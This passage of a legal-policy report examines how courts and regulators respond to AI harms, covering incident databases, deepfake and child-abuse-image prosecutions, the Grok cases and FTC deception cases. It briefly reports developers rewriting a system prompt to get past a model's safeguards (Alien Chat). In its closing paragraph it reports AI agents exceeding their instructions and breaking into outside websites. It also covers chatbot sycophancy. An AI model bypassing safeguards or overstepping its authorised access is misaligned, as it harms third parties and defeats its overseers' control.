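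| Response | Incidents | Share of 1,060 |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 541 | 51.0% |
| Investigation | 357 | 33.7% |
| Legal action | 176 | 16.6% |
| Penalty, such as a fine, ban or criminal charge | 114 | 10.8% |
| Compensation | 65 | 6.1% |

Regulators and other government bodies investigated 220 of these incidents and started legal action in only 23, but they were responsible for the penalties in 101. Penalties were more common than legal action because many regulators can fine a company or public body without going to court. For example, Sweden's privacy authority fined the national police for using Clearview AI's facial recognition without proper authorisation. A count of court opinions would miss that penalty and most of the fines that European data protection authorities impose.

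Xiao and colleagues observe that penalties often follow when AI use breaks an existing law, such as one on privacy, intellectual property or safety. That is close to true by definition, since a regulator needs some law to punish anyone. It would be more useful to know why so many investigations had led to no penalty. No law may have applied, the evidence may have been weak, or the case may still have been open when the researchers looked.

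A larger study found a similar rate of legal action. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) combined 9,705 records from AIAAIC, the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD. They used a language model to identify responses, and found some kind of response in about 6,900 records. Legal or regulatory action appeared in 33.5% to 44.6% of those, depending on the database.

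That range can mislead because it leaves out every record that mentions no response. Lawsuits, arrests and other interventions by courts or police appear in 1,635 records, which is 24% of the records with a response but only 17% of the total. The 17% is almost the same as Xiao and colleagues' 16.6%. This is partly coincidence, because the larger study counts arrests as well as lawsuits and can count an incident more than once if it appears in several databases.

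Both figures could be wrong in either direction. Popchanovska and colleagues used one news article per incident, usually the earliest, so they would have missed many later lawsuits. But they also point out that the news covers lawsuits and fines more than repairs that companies make quietly. Perhaps one recorded incident in six leads to action by a court or the police. The rate for AI harms in general must be far lower, because most never make the news.

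### Missing evidence is not a breach

Some newer laws give companies duties that apply before anyone sues, such as monitoring an AI system after its release. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) checked 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database for evidence that companies had met such duties. They based their checks on provisions of the EU's AI Act, the EU's data protection law (the GDPR) and a risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency. They report that 77.1% of the incidents showed no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires. Only 0.4% showed evidence of the impact assessment that the GDPR requires for risky uses of personal data.

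The researchers used software to search incident reports for keywords about matters such as monitoring, notification and product recalls, so these figures reflect what the reports mention, not how often the law was broken. A journalist writing about a faulty hiring tool has little reason to mention an impact assessment, even if the company carried one out. The study also treats missing evidence inconsistently. It counts missing evidence as non-compliance under the AI Act, but mostly as "insufficient evidence" under the GDPR, a label it gave to 92.2% of the 219 incidents to which the GDPR applied.

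Many of the incidents, which go back to 2020, happened before the duties in the EU's AI Act existed, because the EU adopted the Act in June 2024. NIST's framework is voluntary, so it imposes no legal duties.

Mumtaz and colleagues put most weight on the contrast between incidents that companies detected themselves and those that outsiders found. By their measure, 87.5% of the first group met the AI Act's monitoring duty at least partly, compared with 5.3% of the second. The contrast is partly circular, because they judged whether monitoring existed partly by how the incident came to light.

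The study is more informative about who notices AI failures. Journalists, users, researchers and other outsiders found 456 of the 480. The true proportion found by outsiders is probably lower, since companies can often fix faults they catch early before anyone else hears of them. But if regulators had relied on companies' own monitoring, they would have learned of very few of these incidents. The sample also excludes scams, impersonation, deliberate misuse and copyright disputes, which are among the incidents with the clearest grounds for legal action, so the results cannot be compared directly with the rates of legal action in the other two studies.

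### What incident databases leave out

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes several filters a harm has to pass to enter a database. Someone must be able to detect the harm and recognise that AI was involved. A record must survive and reach a person who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the harm must fit the database's definition of an incident.

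The first two filters resemble the conditions for a lawsuit. A harm that nobody notices, or that nobody can trace to an AI system, is missing from both the databases and the courts. Comparing the two therefore understates how many serious harms never lead to a court case.

Databases are likely to record sudden, dramatic harm to an English-speaking consumer but miss slow harm spread across many people. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where the press does not write in English. The selection also depends on a small number of volunteers. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of the AI Incident Database's 5,866 submissions, mostly by sending in articles they happened to read.

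Collections of reported AI harms are very unlikely to include ordinary sycophancy, because satisfied users have no event to report. Sycophancy appears in them when a user dies or goes to hospital and a journalist connects this to the chatbot.

Mengesha and colleagues studied how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in US users who had raised the subject. The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But using OpenAI's published figures and data on chatbot use, they estimated that there were about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

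The estimate could be far off because it assumes that other companies' chatbots and users resemble OpenAI's. It also counts conversations, most of which presumably did not end in injury, while half of the 2025 entries concern individual suicides, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. But even if the estimate for 2025 were a thousand times too high, there would still have been 4,000 conversations and only a dozen entries.

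Database entries rose sixfold in a year, while the estimated number of harmful conversations rose by about two thirds. Conversations about suicide or self-harm tripled over the same period, from 4 million to 12 million, so the proportion that were harmful fell from about 60% to a third. Someone relying on the database would have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous per conversation, when they were probably becoming safer.

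Databases can also undercount harms that fit existing legal categories well. Mengesha and colleagues think that sexual deepfakes are now too common to track one incident at a time, and that surveys would measure them better. So a low count may mean that a harm is rare, hard to see, or so common that it is no longer news.

### Do severe incidents draw more legal action?

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates the severity of every incident in the AI Incident Database from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) describes the version of 10 June 2026, which covered 1,498 incidents and rated each for ten kinds of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and invasion of privacy. An additional rating of 0 meant that no harm of that kind was recorded.

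None of the studies discussed here connects these ratings to lawsuits, prosecutions or fines, and Giudici and colleagues mention no field for legal outcomes in the tracker. Mumtaz and colleagues compared serious and less serious incidents on evidence of good governance, but not on legal action. These studies therefore do not show whether severe incidents draw more enforcement.

The severity ratings alone weakly suggest that the law may concentrate on the worst harms. Giudici and colleagues calculated how far the scores for each kind of harm lean towards the severe end. For direct harm, malicious content ranked highest, and that category presumably includes sexual deepfakes, which prosecutors pursue. But according to the AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, the levels are relative to each kind of harm. A 4 for malicious content may not be as bad as a 4 for physical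 injury, so the ranking does not show whether the law concentrates on the worst harms.

The ten kinds of harm also fit chatbots badly. They don't include manipulation or emotional dependence, although MIT now lists 13 categories. Only 42 of the 1,498 incidents fall under human-computer interaction, which covers problems such as relying too heavily on AI, while 567 fall under malicious actors.

The scores are uncertain. A language model produces them from the reports that people submit, and TIME reported that researchers had not yet fully validated the method. Better software would solve only part of the problem. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, found that some uncertainty about the cause, extent and severity of harm is unavoidable.

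A proper test would begin by tracing each incident to any legal result, including settlements, state lawsuits, prosecutions and regulators' fines. It would have to allow several years for cases to develop. The people rating severity should not know whether anyone sued, because a legal complaint describes injuries in detail and would probably push their ratings up. Lawyers would separately judge whether a legal hook existed at the time of the harm. Researchers could then estimate a model such as

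$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta S + \gamma K + \delta M$$

where *p* is the chance of legal action, *S* is the severity rating, *K* is 1 if a legal hook existed and 0 if not, and *M* is the amount of news coverage. The constant *α* sets the baseline, and the other Greek letters measure how much each factor matters. If enforcement follows legal categories and not severity, *γ* should be large and *β* close to zero. Since ratings are not comparable across kinds of harm, researchers would need to estimate *β* separately for each kind, and they would soon run short of severe cases. Only 10 of the 1,498 incidents have the top rating for direct financial harm.

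Even a much larger database could be misleading, since incidents often make the news only because someone sued. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 harms are severe, and that people sue over one in ten regardless of severity. A database that recorded every severe harm, but recorded mild ones only when someone sued, would contain 100 severe harms with 10 lawsuits and 90 mild harms with 90 lawsuits. Severe harms would seem far less likely to lead to lawsuits, although severity had made no difference. To avoid this, researchers would have to find harms some other way, such as by surveying a random sample of chatbot users or getting access to companies' logs.

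## Criminal prosecutions: sexual images, fraud and helping a crime

AI harms are easiest to prosecute when the output itself is illegal. To convict someone of possessing child abuse images, for example, prosecutors need the images and proof that the defendant knew what they were. They don't have to trace an injury to a particular picture, and in the United States Section 230 gives no protection against federal criminal charges, so they avoid most of the obstacles that defeat other AI cases.

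### Child sexual abuse images

British law has banned indecent "pseudo-photographs" of children since 1994. The term covers any image that looks like a photograph, however it was made, so the ban already applied to photorealistic AI images when image generators became popular nearly thirty years later. In October 2024 a court in Bolton sentenced Hugh Nelson to 18 years in prison. He had used AI software to turn ordinary photographs of real children into abuse images, some of them for paying customers. He had also encouraged other men to rape children, so his sentence was only partly for the images.

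The First Amendment makes American law more complicated. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on images that merely appear to show children, because it covered images made without harming a child. Prosecutors can still bring child pornography charges if an image shows an identifiable real child. If the child is invented, they usually have to charge obscenity, which means proving that the image is sexual, patently offensive and without serious artistic, literary, political or scientific value. Even then, a 1969 ruling protects people who merely keep obscene material at home. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin applied that ruling to dismiss a possession charge against Steven Anderegg, who was accused of generating thousands of obscene images of invented children. The production and distribution charges survived, and the government appealed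 the dismissal.

State courts can impose very long sentences. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) mentions a 135-year sentence for possessing child abuse images, though only some of those images were made with AI. Another defendant faced 100 charges in April 2026, 46 of them over AI-made images. Florida had raised the penalty for such images the month before.

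Reports of child sexual abuse material linked to AI are rising quickly. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that traces such material, found 3,440 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received more than a million reports linked to generative AI in 2025, up from 67,000 the year before. Most of the million came from Amazon, which had found known abuse images in data it had gathered to train models, so those reports don't show how many new images people make with AI.

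### Intimate images made without consent

Offences covering sexual deepfakes of adults are newer, and they mostly depend on whether the person depicted consented. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate forgery of an identifiable adult online without their consent, if the publisher intends harm or causes it and the image is not a matter of public concern. The offence covers only forgeries that a reasonable person could not tell from a genuine picture, so it excludes obvious cartoons. The maximum sentence is two years, or three if the victim is a child.

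James Strahler's 15-year sentence was the first in a case under the Act. Most of it must rest on the older cyberstalking and obscenity counts, so prosecutors could have put him in prison for a long time without the new offence. The Act makes more difference when a case involves one forged picture of one adult and no stalking.

In Britain it is an offence to share an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to threaten to, even if AI made it. Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, notes that since 6 February 2026 it has also been illegal to create such an image or to request one. The ban on requests applies readily to chatbot users, because typing the prompt is an offence even though software makes the picture. In France the penalty for a sexual deepfake is up to two years in prison and a €60,000 fine, according to *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített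 nők deepfake-jei ügyében* (itmania.hu, a Hungarian news site).

South Korea went further in 2024 and made it a crime to knowingly watch a sexual deepfake, punishable by up to three years in prison. That October, a Seoul court gave a 10-year sentence to the main offender in a group that had made sexual images of women from Seoul National University. An appeal court later reduced the sentence. Police arrested 682 people over sexual deepfakes in 2024, 548 of them teenagers.

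### Fraud with cloned voices and faces

Fraud laws in the US, England and China apply easily to AI scams because they don't depend on how the scammer made the lie convincing. US wire fraud requires a scheme to get money or property through important false statements, an intent to defraud, and an electronic communication such as a phone call. It normally carries up to 20 years in prison. In England, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false statement in order to gain money or cause a loss, even if nobody pays, and the maximum sentence is 10 years. In China, the maximum is life imprisonment.

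This helps prosecutors, but it also makes AI fraud hard to count, because a court can convict someone of fraud without recording whether the voice on the phone was synthetic. The best-known cases drew attention for the money lost rather than the sentences. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfaked colleagues. That October, Hong Kong police arrested 27 people over a separate romance scam that took about $46 million with the help of deepfaked faces on video calls. In Italy in 2025, scammers cloned the defence minister's voice and persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to send nearly €1 million, which police traced to a Dutch account and froze.

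So a law that clearly covers the crime does not guarantee a conviction. Finding the scammers, who often work from another country, is harder than finding a law they have broken, and regulators have begun to look instead at the companies that carry the scams. On 3 December 2026 the EU announced a provisional finding that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes millions of scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram, some of which used AI to impersonate public figures who had supposedly grown rich from an investment. The Commission faults Meta partly for failing to assess how severe and how probable the risk was. This law therefore requires a company to weigh severity, which is unusual in this field. However, the case is regulatory, so it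 could lead to a fine of up to 6% of Meta's worldwide turnover but not to a prison sentence.

### The Grok images

In late 2025 reports emerged that Grok, the chatbot that xAI had built into the social network X, would undress people in photographs on request. *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, describes photo-realistic images of women and children with their clothes removed. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that some images showed children in sexualised positions or coming to physical harm, and puts the number of child abuse images at 23,000 or more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated that figure from a sample. A sexualised image of a child does not always meet the legal definition of abuse material, but even a small fraction of 23,000 would be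 a very large criminal case.

Indonesia and Malaysia responded most quickly, blocking Grok in January 2026 without proving an offence. They restored access within weeks. Authorities elsewhere opened cases under whatever law they had, and those cases have moved slowly.

| Authority | Law | Subject | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom (UK) | Online Safety Act | X's duties on illegal content | Open, with no provisional finding by 14 October 2026 |
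| Information Commissioner's Office (UK) | Data protection law | How X and xAI used personal data in Grok | Opened 3 February 2026 |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | X's handling of the risks from Grok | Unresolved on 3 December 2026 |
| Paris prosecutors and investigating judges | Criminal law | Suspected complicity in distributing child abuse images; sexual deepfakes | Judges in charge since May 2026; prosecutor still seeking formal investigation of Elon Musk in August |
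| Virginia and Oregon attorneys general | State law, civil suits | Allegedly weak safeguards | Filed 23 November 2026 |

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened its investigation a week later. It can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But the Online Safety Act mainly regulates search engines and services where users share material with each other. It covers an illegal image that Grok posts on X, but generally not the same image made in a private session on the separate Grok app. If the image made on the app is pornographic, the company must keep children from seeing it. Ofcom said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images on the standalone app. The victim's injury may be much the same in both cases, although circulation on X would usually make it worse.

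Ofcom also looked at whether children could reach pornography on X, and found that some age-restricted material was open to accounts without proof of age. X fixed this, so Ofcom announced in October that it would concentrate on illegal content, without making any finding on X's duties to protect children (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026).

The EU case began on 26 January. Very large platforms must identify and reduce the risks their services create, but Vergnolle found that X had published three annual risk reports without assessing Grok. In one, it classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that if the Commission cannot succeed here, where the content is least defensible, it will hardly do better with disinformation or addictive design. She also doubts that Europe needed the ban on AI "nudification" tools that took effect in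 December 2026, since it had not finished enforcing its existing rules.

Of the cases in the table, only the French one is a criminal investigation. Two members of parliament complained to Paris prosecutors on 2 January, and the prosecutors added the complaint to an inquiry into X already under way. French police searched X's Paris office with Europol, the EU's police agency, on 3 February, as Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Musk did not appear for questioning on 20 April. In May prosecutors handed the inquiry to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Being placed under formal investigation comes before any trial and is not a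 finding of guilt. Musk had called the original inquiry politically motivated. In late August Johanna Brousse, the head of the prosecutors' cybercrime section, was still calling for the formal investigation in a forthcoming book, according to Noude's *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (2026).

The French case is based on complicity, so prosecutors will have to show that the accused people or companies knowingly helped others commit the offences. Some allegations in the American complaints would be relevant to that question. Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026), an automated summary of a Wired article, reports that Virginia accuses the defendants of seeing a "market opportunity" in sexualised images of real people. (SpaceX, another Musk company, bought xAI in February.) The states cite safety instructions to presume good faith and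 not to assume that "teenage" or "girl" meant a minor. They also allege that xAI sent tens of thousands of incomplete reports to the US clearing house for child abuse images, which could not act on 90% of them. If so, the incomplete reports also made it harder to catch the users.

xAI has tried to place the blame on users. In July it sued a 67-year-old man in Texas, accusing him of using Grok to sexualise images of adults and children, as reported in 24matins' *Un utilisateur de Grok poursuivi par xAI après des demandes de deepfakes* (2026). The company had announced technical restrictions in January, but a Wired investigation in June still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. According to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), SpaceX put its legal risks connected with Grok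 at more than €460 million in papers for its stock market listing.

### Alien Chat and the meaning of "making"

Chinese prosecutors have gone further and put developers in prison. Alien Chat, a companion chatbot launched in June 2023, offered young people intimacy and emotional support. According to 扬子晚报's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026), a newspaper summary of the trial judgment, its developers connected the app to a language model from outside China. They then rewrote the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to get past the model's moral limits. About 116,000 people registered, and 24,000 of them paid a total of 3.63 million yuan (roughly $500,000). Examiners sampled 12,495 chats by 150 paying users and classed 3,618 (29%) as obscene. The obscene chats involved 141 of the 150 users.

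A user's complaint led to two arrests in April 2024, but the authorities disagreed about the offence, according to *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判* (刘, 2026). Police detained one of the developers on suspicion of making obscene material for profit. Prosecutors approved the arrest for making and disseminating it and for misusing an information network, but eventually charged only dissemination. In September 2025 the trial court convicted both developers of making obscene material and sentenced one to four years and the other to 18 months. On 3 December 2026 a Shanghai appeal court changed the offence to making and disseminating obscene material and left the sentences unchanged.

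"Disseminating" and "making" are both awkward words for what a chatbot does. Disseminating normally means passing material to other people, but each of these chats went only to the user who had helped write it. Making is awkward because the model wrote the rest of each chat. The trial court relied largely on the rewritten prompt, which had made the obscene output possible.

A court in Yuyao, in eastern China, gave fuller reasoning when it convicted six people who had modified a model to produce sexual text and pictures. They had earned about $24,000 from a service that generated more than 370,000 images. They argued that users chose the characters and typed the instructions. *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026), a report in China's Legal Daily (法治日报), says the court rejected this argument because users could act only within a framework that the defendants had built. The court found that the defendants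 had substantial control over the output, so their conduct had directly caused it. Their sentences ranged from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and they did not appeal.

This reasoning treats a model's output as the developer's act, at least when the developer deliberately breaks the model's safeguards. It would be much harder to apply to a company whose users get round safeguards the company tried to maintain. The reasoning also depends on a broad obscenity law. Several American companies openly sell sexual chat to adults, and a prosecution in the United States over text between a chatbot and a willing adult would face serious First Amendment objections.

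### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

Florida is pursuing an AI company without relying on an offence about content. In April 2026 its attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University a year earlier. Uthmeier says that the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, asked ChatGPT what gun and ammunition to use and when he would find more people on campus, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026).

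Under Florida law, someone who aids, abets or counsels a crime that is committed or attempted can be as guilty as the person who commits it. Prosecutors have to prove that the helper intended the crime to happen and did or said something to assist or encourage it. Advice about ammunition could meet the second requirement, but intent is harder to prove because no one has suggested that anyone at OpenAI wanted a shooting or read the messages beforehand. Uthmeier in effect conceded this problem when he said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder", since a court cannot try ChatGPT.

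The investigators appear to be looking for responsible people inside the company. The Florida Attorney General demanded OpenAI's policies and training materials on users' threats and on reporting crimes to the police, and lists of its managers and ChatGPT staff as of three dates, including the day of the shooting. Such records could show that employees knew about a danger and ignored it. That isn't the same as intending a murder, but it might support a charge of manslaughter by culpable negligence, which in Florida requires something close to reckless disregard for human life. Prosecutors would also have to prove that ChatGPT's answers contributed to the deaths. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was not responsible, and said it had proactively shared information with law enforcement.

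The closest Supreme Court decision favours OpenAI. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case, the court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by running services that the terrorists' organisation used. Florida could respond that giving a user specific advice, as ChatGPT allegedly did here, is a more direct connection to a crime than hosting posts.

Florida had not brought criminal charges by late September. Rohrer (2026), in *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*, reported on 8 September that the investigation was still under way and that Uthmeier wanted new legislation. Three weeks later, Rohrer (2026), in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, still described criminal charges only as possible, while the state's separate civil suit went ahead. Uthmeier's request for a new law suggests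 some doubt about whether existing law is adequate, though it is not an admission that it is inadequate.

### Users, makers and the gravity of the crime

Outside China, every convicted defendant described above had used an AI tool to commit a crime, and none had developed the tool. There are far more users than developers, so users would outnumber developers in court even if prosecutors treated both alike. Prosecutors can also prove a user's intent more easily. They can mostly charge developers where the tool's output is a banned type of content, as in Shanghai and Yuyao and perhaps in Paris.

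The severity of the harm probably helps explain why prosecutors concentrate on sexual images. Abuse images that use real children's faces injure those children, and victims of sexual deepfakes can lose jobs, friends and their sense of safety. For child abuse images in particular, the legal category largely matches the severity of the harm. Severity can also affect the sentence once a case fits an offence. One of the Yuyao judges said that courts should consider how far images had spread and give less weight to the number of images, because AI can produce so many with one click.

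The punishment matches the harm less well in the Alien Chat case, where a developer was sentenced to four years over conversations that customers had paid for and, in most cases, presumably wanted. Some users may have been minors or have become unhealthily attached to the app, but the charge did not depend on either. By contrast, nobody at OpenAI has been charged over a shooting that killed two people. The comparison is rough, because China punishes obscenity much more severely than the United States does and because Florida has already charged the alleged gunman.

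## Consumer protection law: punishing what companies say about AI

Prosecutors would have to prove intent or something close to recklessness to convict anyone at OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting. Consumer protection law lets Florida's civil lawyers ask the simpler question of whether the company told the truth about how safe ChatGPT was. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has built nearly all of its recent AI cases on similar questions.

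### Deception and unfairness

The FTC Act bans deceptive or unfair practices, and every state has a similar statute. Under the tests that Gillis and colleagues set out, a claim is deceptive if it misleads or is likely to mislead consumers who interpret it reasonably, and if it is material, meaning that it could affect what they decide to buy or do. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

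Deception is usually easier to prove because much of the evidence is the company's own advertising. Workado, for example, sold software that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the true figure for general text was 53%, according to Everything PR News' *What Is Operation AI Comply?* (2026), a guide for marketers. To bring the case, the FTC needed an advertisement and a test result. It did not have to find a student wrongly accused of cheating because of the software, or show that Workado meant to mislead anyone. If Workado had advertised 53%, it could probably have kept selling the same software.

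An unfairness case needs more evidence. In the earlier invented example, a chatbot's flattery costs ten million users five dollars each, or $50 million in all. The company would reply that users can avoid the injury by closing the app at any time, and that the flattery has benefits. If it made the chatbot worth six dollars more to each user, the benefits would total $60 million, which exceeds the injury, and the practice would not be unfair. That defence is plausible because people in experiments rate flattering answers as better. Gillis and colleagues find that regulators have not settled how to judge avoidability or weigh benefits even for lending algorithms, where the injuries are mostly financial.

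A deception case also avoids several obstacles that defeat other lawsuits over AI. The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising, and Section 230 does not cover what a company says about its own product. The enforcer also does not have to prove that the product caused any particular injury.

Lawyers therefore have good reason to treat a case about a dangerous product as one about false advertising. Suppose a chatbot gives medical advice and the user dies. In a wrongful death suit, the family has to prove that the advice caused the death, whereas in a consumer protection case, the state has to prove that the company called the chatbot safe when it was not, and can use the death as evidence.

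### The FTC's cases

In September 2024 the FTC announced Operation AI Comply, a group of five cases. Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, said there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". The table below covers those five cases and six later matters. *FTC Cracks Down on Deceptive AI Claims and Schemes* (Werner 2024, updated August 2025) gives the outcomes for Ascend Ecom and Ecommerce Empire Builders. The details on Click Profit come from AlgeriaTech, a technology news site.

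| Case | Conduct the FTC alleged | Legal theory | Sanction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBA Machine | Guaranteed income from online shops that used AI tools | Deception | Temporary halt; a receiver took control | Still in court in September 2024 |
| DoNotPay | Sold a "robot lawyer" without testing it against human lawyers | Deception | $193,000; notice to subscribers; limits on claims | Final order, January 2025 |
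| Rytr | Sold a tool that wrote fake customer reviews | Unfairness; supplying the means to deceive | 20-year ban on selling review-writing services | Set aside, December 2025 |
| Ascend Ecom | Promised income from AI-powered online shops | Deception | Permanent ban on selling business opportunities; assets handed over for refunds | Resolved, mid-2025 |
| Ecommerce Empire Builders | Promised large profits from an "AI-powered" business | Deception | Permanent ban on selling business opportunities; assets handed over for refunds | Resolved, mid-2025 |
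| Evolv | Made unsupported claims about an AI weapons scanner | Deception | Limits on claims; some schools could cancel; no payment | Settled, November 2024 |
| Workado | Claimed 98% accuracy for an AI detector | Deception | Evidence required for claims; notice to users | Final order, August 2025 |
| Click Profit | Promised passive income from an AI system | Deception | Judgment of more than $20 million | Judgment against the company |
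| Growth Cave | Claimed that AI software would do nearly all the work of setting up a course | Deception | $48.6 million in judgments, partly suspended; bans | Settled, January 2026 |
| Air AI | Made false claims about earnings, refunds and its AI products | Deception | $18 million judgment, mostly suspended; $50,000 to pay; ban | Settled, March 2026 |
| Cox Media Group, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works | Sold an AI advertising service that did not exist | Deception; for the two smaller firms, also supplying the means to deceive | $930,000; limits on claims for 20 years | Final orders, August 2026 |

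Ten of the eleven cases concern what a company claimed about its AI. Only the Rytr case was about what an AI system produced, and the FTC has withdrawn it. The list is incomplete. *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) counts more than a dozen cases that the FTC began in 2025 alone. But those are "AI washing" cases, in which companies exaggerate or invent what their AI can do, so adding them would increase the imbalance.

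The Cox Media Group orders show how little a case of this kind may have to do with AI. Cox and its two partners told small businesses that their "Active Listening" service picked up conversations through phones and other smart devices, then used an algorithm to choose who should see an advert. According to the FTC, the firms had not listened to anyone and were reselling email lists at a markup. The customers they deceived were the small businesses. Cox must pay $880,000 and the other two firms $25,000 each towards refunds. The FTC added that collecting people's voices without proper consent would also have been illegal if the service had worked as advertised.

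PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026) reported that none of the three companies admitted wrongdoing. For 20 years they must keep records, including any evidence that contradicts their advertising claims, and they could be fined up to $53,088 each time they violate the orders. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of the FTC Act, so such an order matters mostly if the company misbehaves again.

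The payments match customers' financial losses more closely than the danger they faced. Growth Cave's customers lost nearly $50 million, and the judgments total about the same amount. Evolv paid nothing, although it sold weapons scanners to schools, where a missed gun could lead to deaths. This is partly because the FTC's usual financial remedy is a refund, and some schools received a similar remedy through the right to cancel their contracts.

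### The Rytr reversal

Rytr sold a writing assistant that could produce an unlimited number of customer reviews. In a 2024 complaint, the FTC alleged that the tool made up specific details that subscribers had never supplied, and that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews. The FTC called the service unfair because it was likely to fill the market with fake reviews. It also accused Rytr of giving subscribers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive people. The means and instrumentalities doctrine makes a supplier liable for a customer's deception.

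The commissioners approved the case three to two. Andrew Ferguson, who voted against it, argued that the tool had lawful uses and that nobody had alleged Rytr knew of any deceptive ones. By December 2025 Ferguson was chairman, and he and the other remaining commissioner set the order aside. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* explains that they rejected both legal theories and found that the order burdened innovation, contrary to President Trump's AI Action Plan. The FTC still uses the supplier doctrine and later applied it to MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, but those firms had provided sales material that was itself false.

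The statute and the facts about Rytr were the same at both votes. The law of unfairness was loose enough to support either result, so the commissioners' views decided the matter. Legal categories therefore don't fully determine enforcement, because even when a broad category allows a case about an AI system's output, officials have to want to bring it.

In December 2023 the FTC, under earlier leadership, accused Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, of using facial recognition without reasonable safeguards. The system had wrongly matched shoppers to suspected shoplifters, and staff had followed or searched some of those shoppers. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance. Shoppers could hardly have avoided the injury, because the chain had not told them about the system. Chatbot users know they are using a chatbot, so unfairness would be harder to prove against OpenAI.

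### Steering a model as a form of deception

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a way to apply deception law to a model's answers. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) assumes that companies sell AI systems, openly or by implication, as tools that give accurate and useful answers. A company that deliberately steers its model towards some other aim without telling users may therefore be deceiving them. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the FTC generally excuses errors caused by the technology's limits, because the company did not intend them.

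The proposal is mainly political. A December 2025 executive order directed the FTC to address state laws that require companies to alter truthful outputs. The FTC (2026) singled out Colorado's AI law, which it said appeared to push developers towards the state's "ideological objectives". The agency also suggested that federal law overrides such state laws where the two conflict.

The same reasoning could still apply to sycophancy. A user who asks whether a business plan is sound wants an accurate answer. If a company trained its chatbot to keep that user talking, and knew that this made it flatter people, the chatbot would be serving an aim the user had not requested. The FTC has not proposed using the theory this way. It would also have to show that the company chose the flattery, and OpenAI has described the flattery in its GPT-4o update as accidental.

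Keith Fentonmiller attacks the whole approach in Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026). He points out that the FTC's proposed statement does not identify a single false advertisement or deceived consumer. He also argues that the Supreme Court regards what the FTC calls steering as editing, which the First Amendment protects. In 2004 the FTC declined to challenge Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced" because it would have had to judge the news itself. Fentonmiller's objection is strongest where a chatbot answers political questions and weaker where a company makes a checkable promise, such as an accuracy rate. Comments closed on 31 July, and the statement was still a proposal in August.

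### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, as the Associated Press reported in *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their AI agents had gone beyond instructions and broken into outside websites. The agency had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026).

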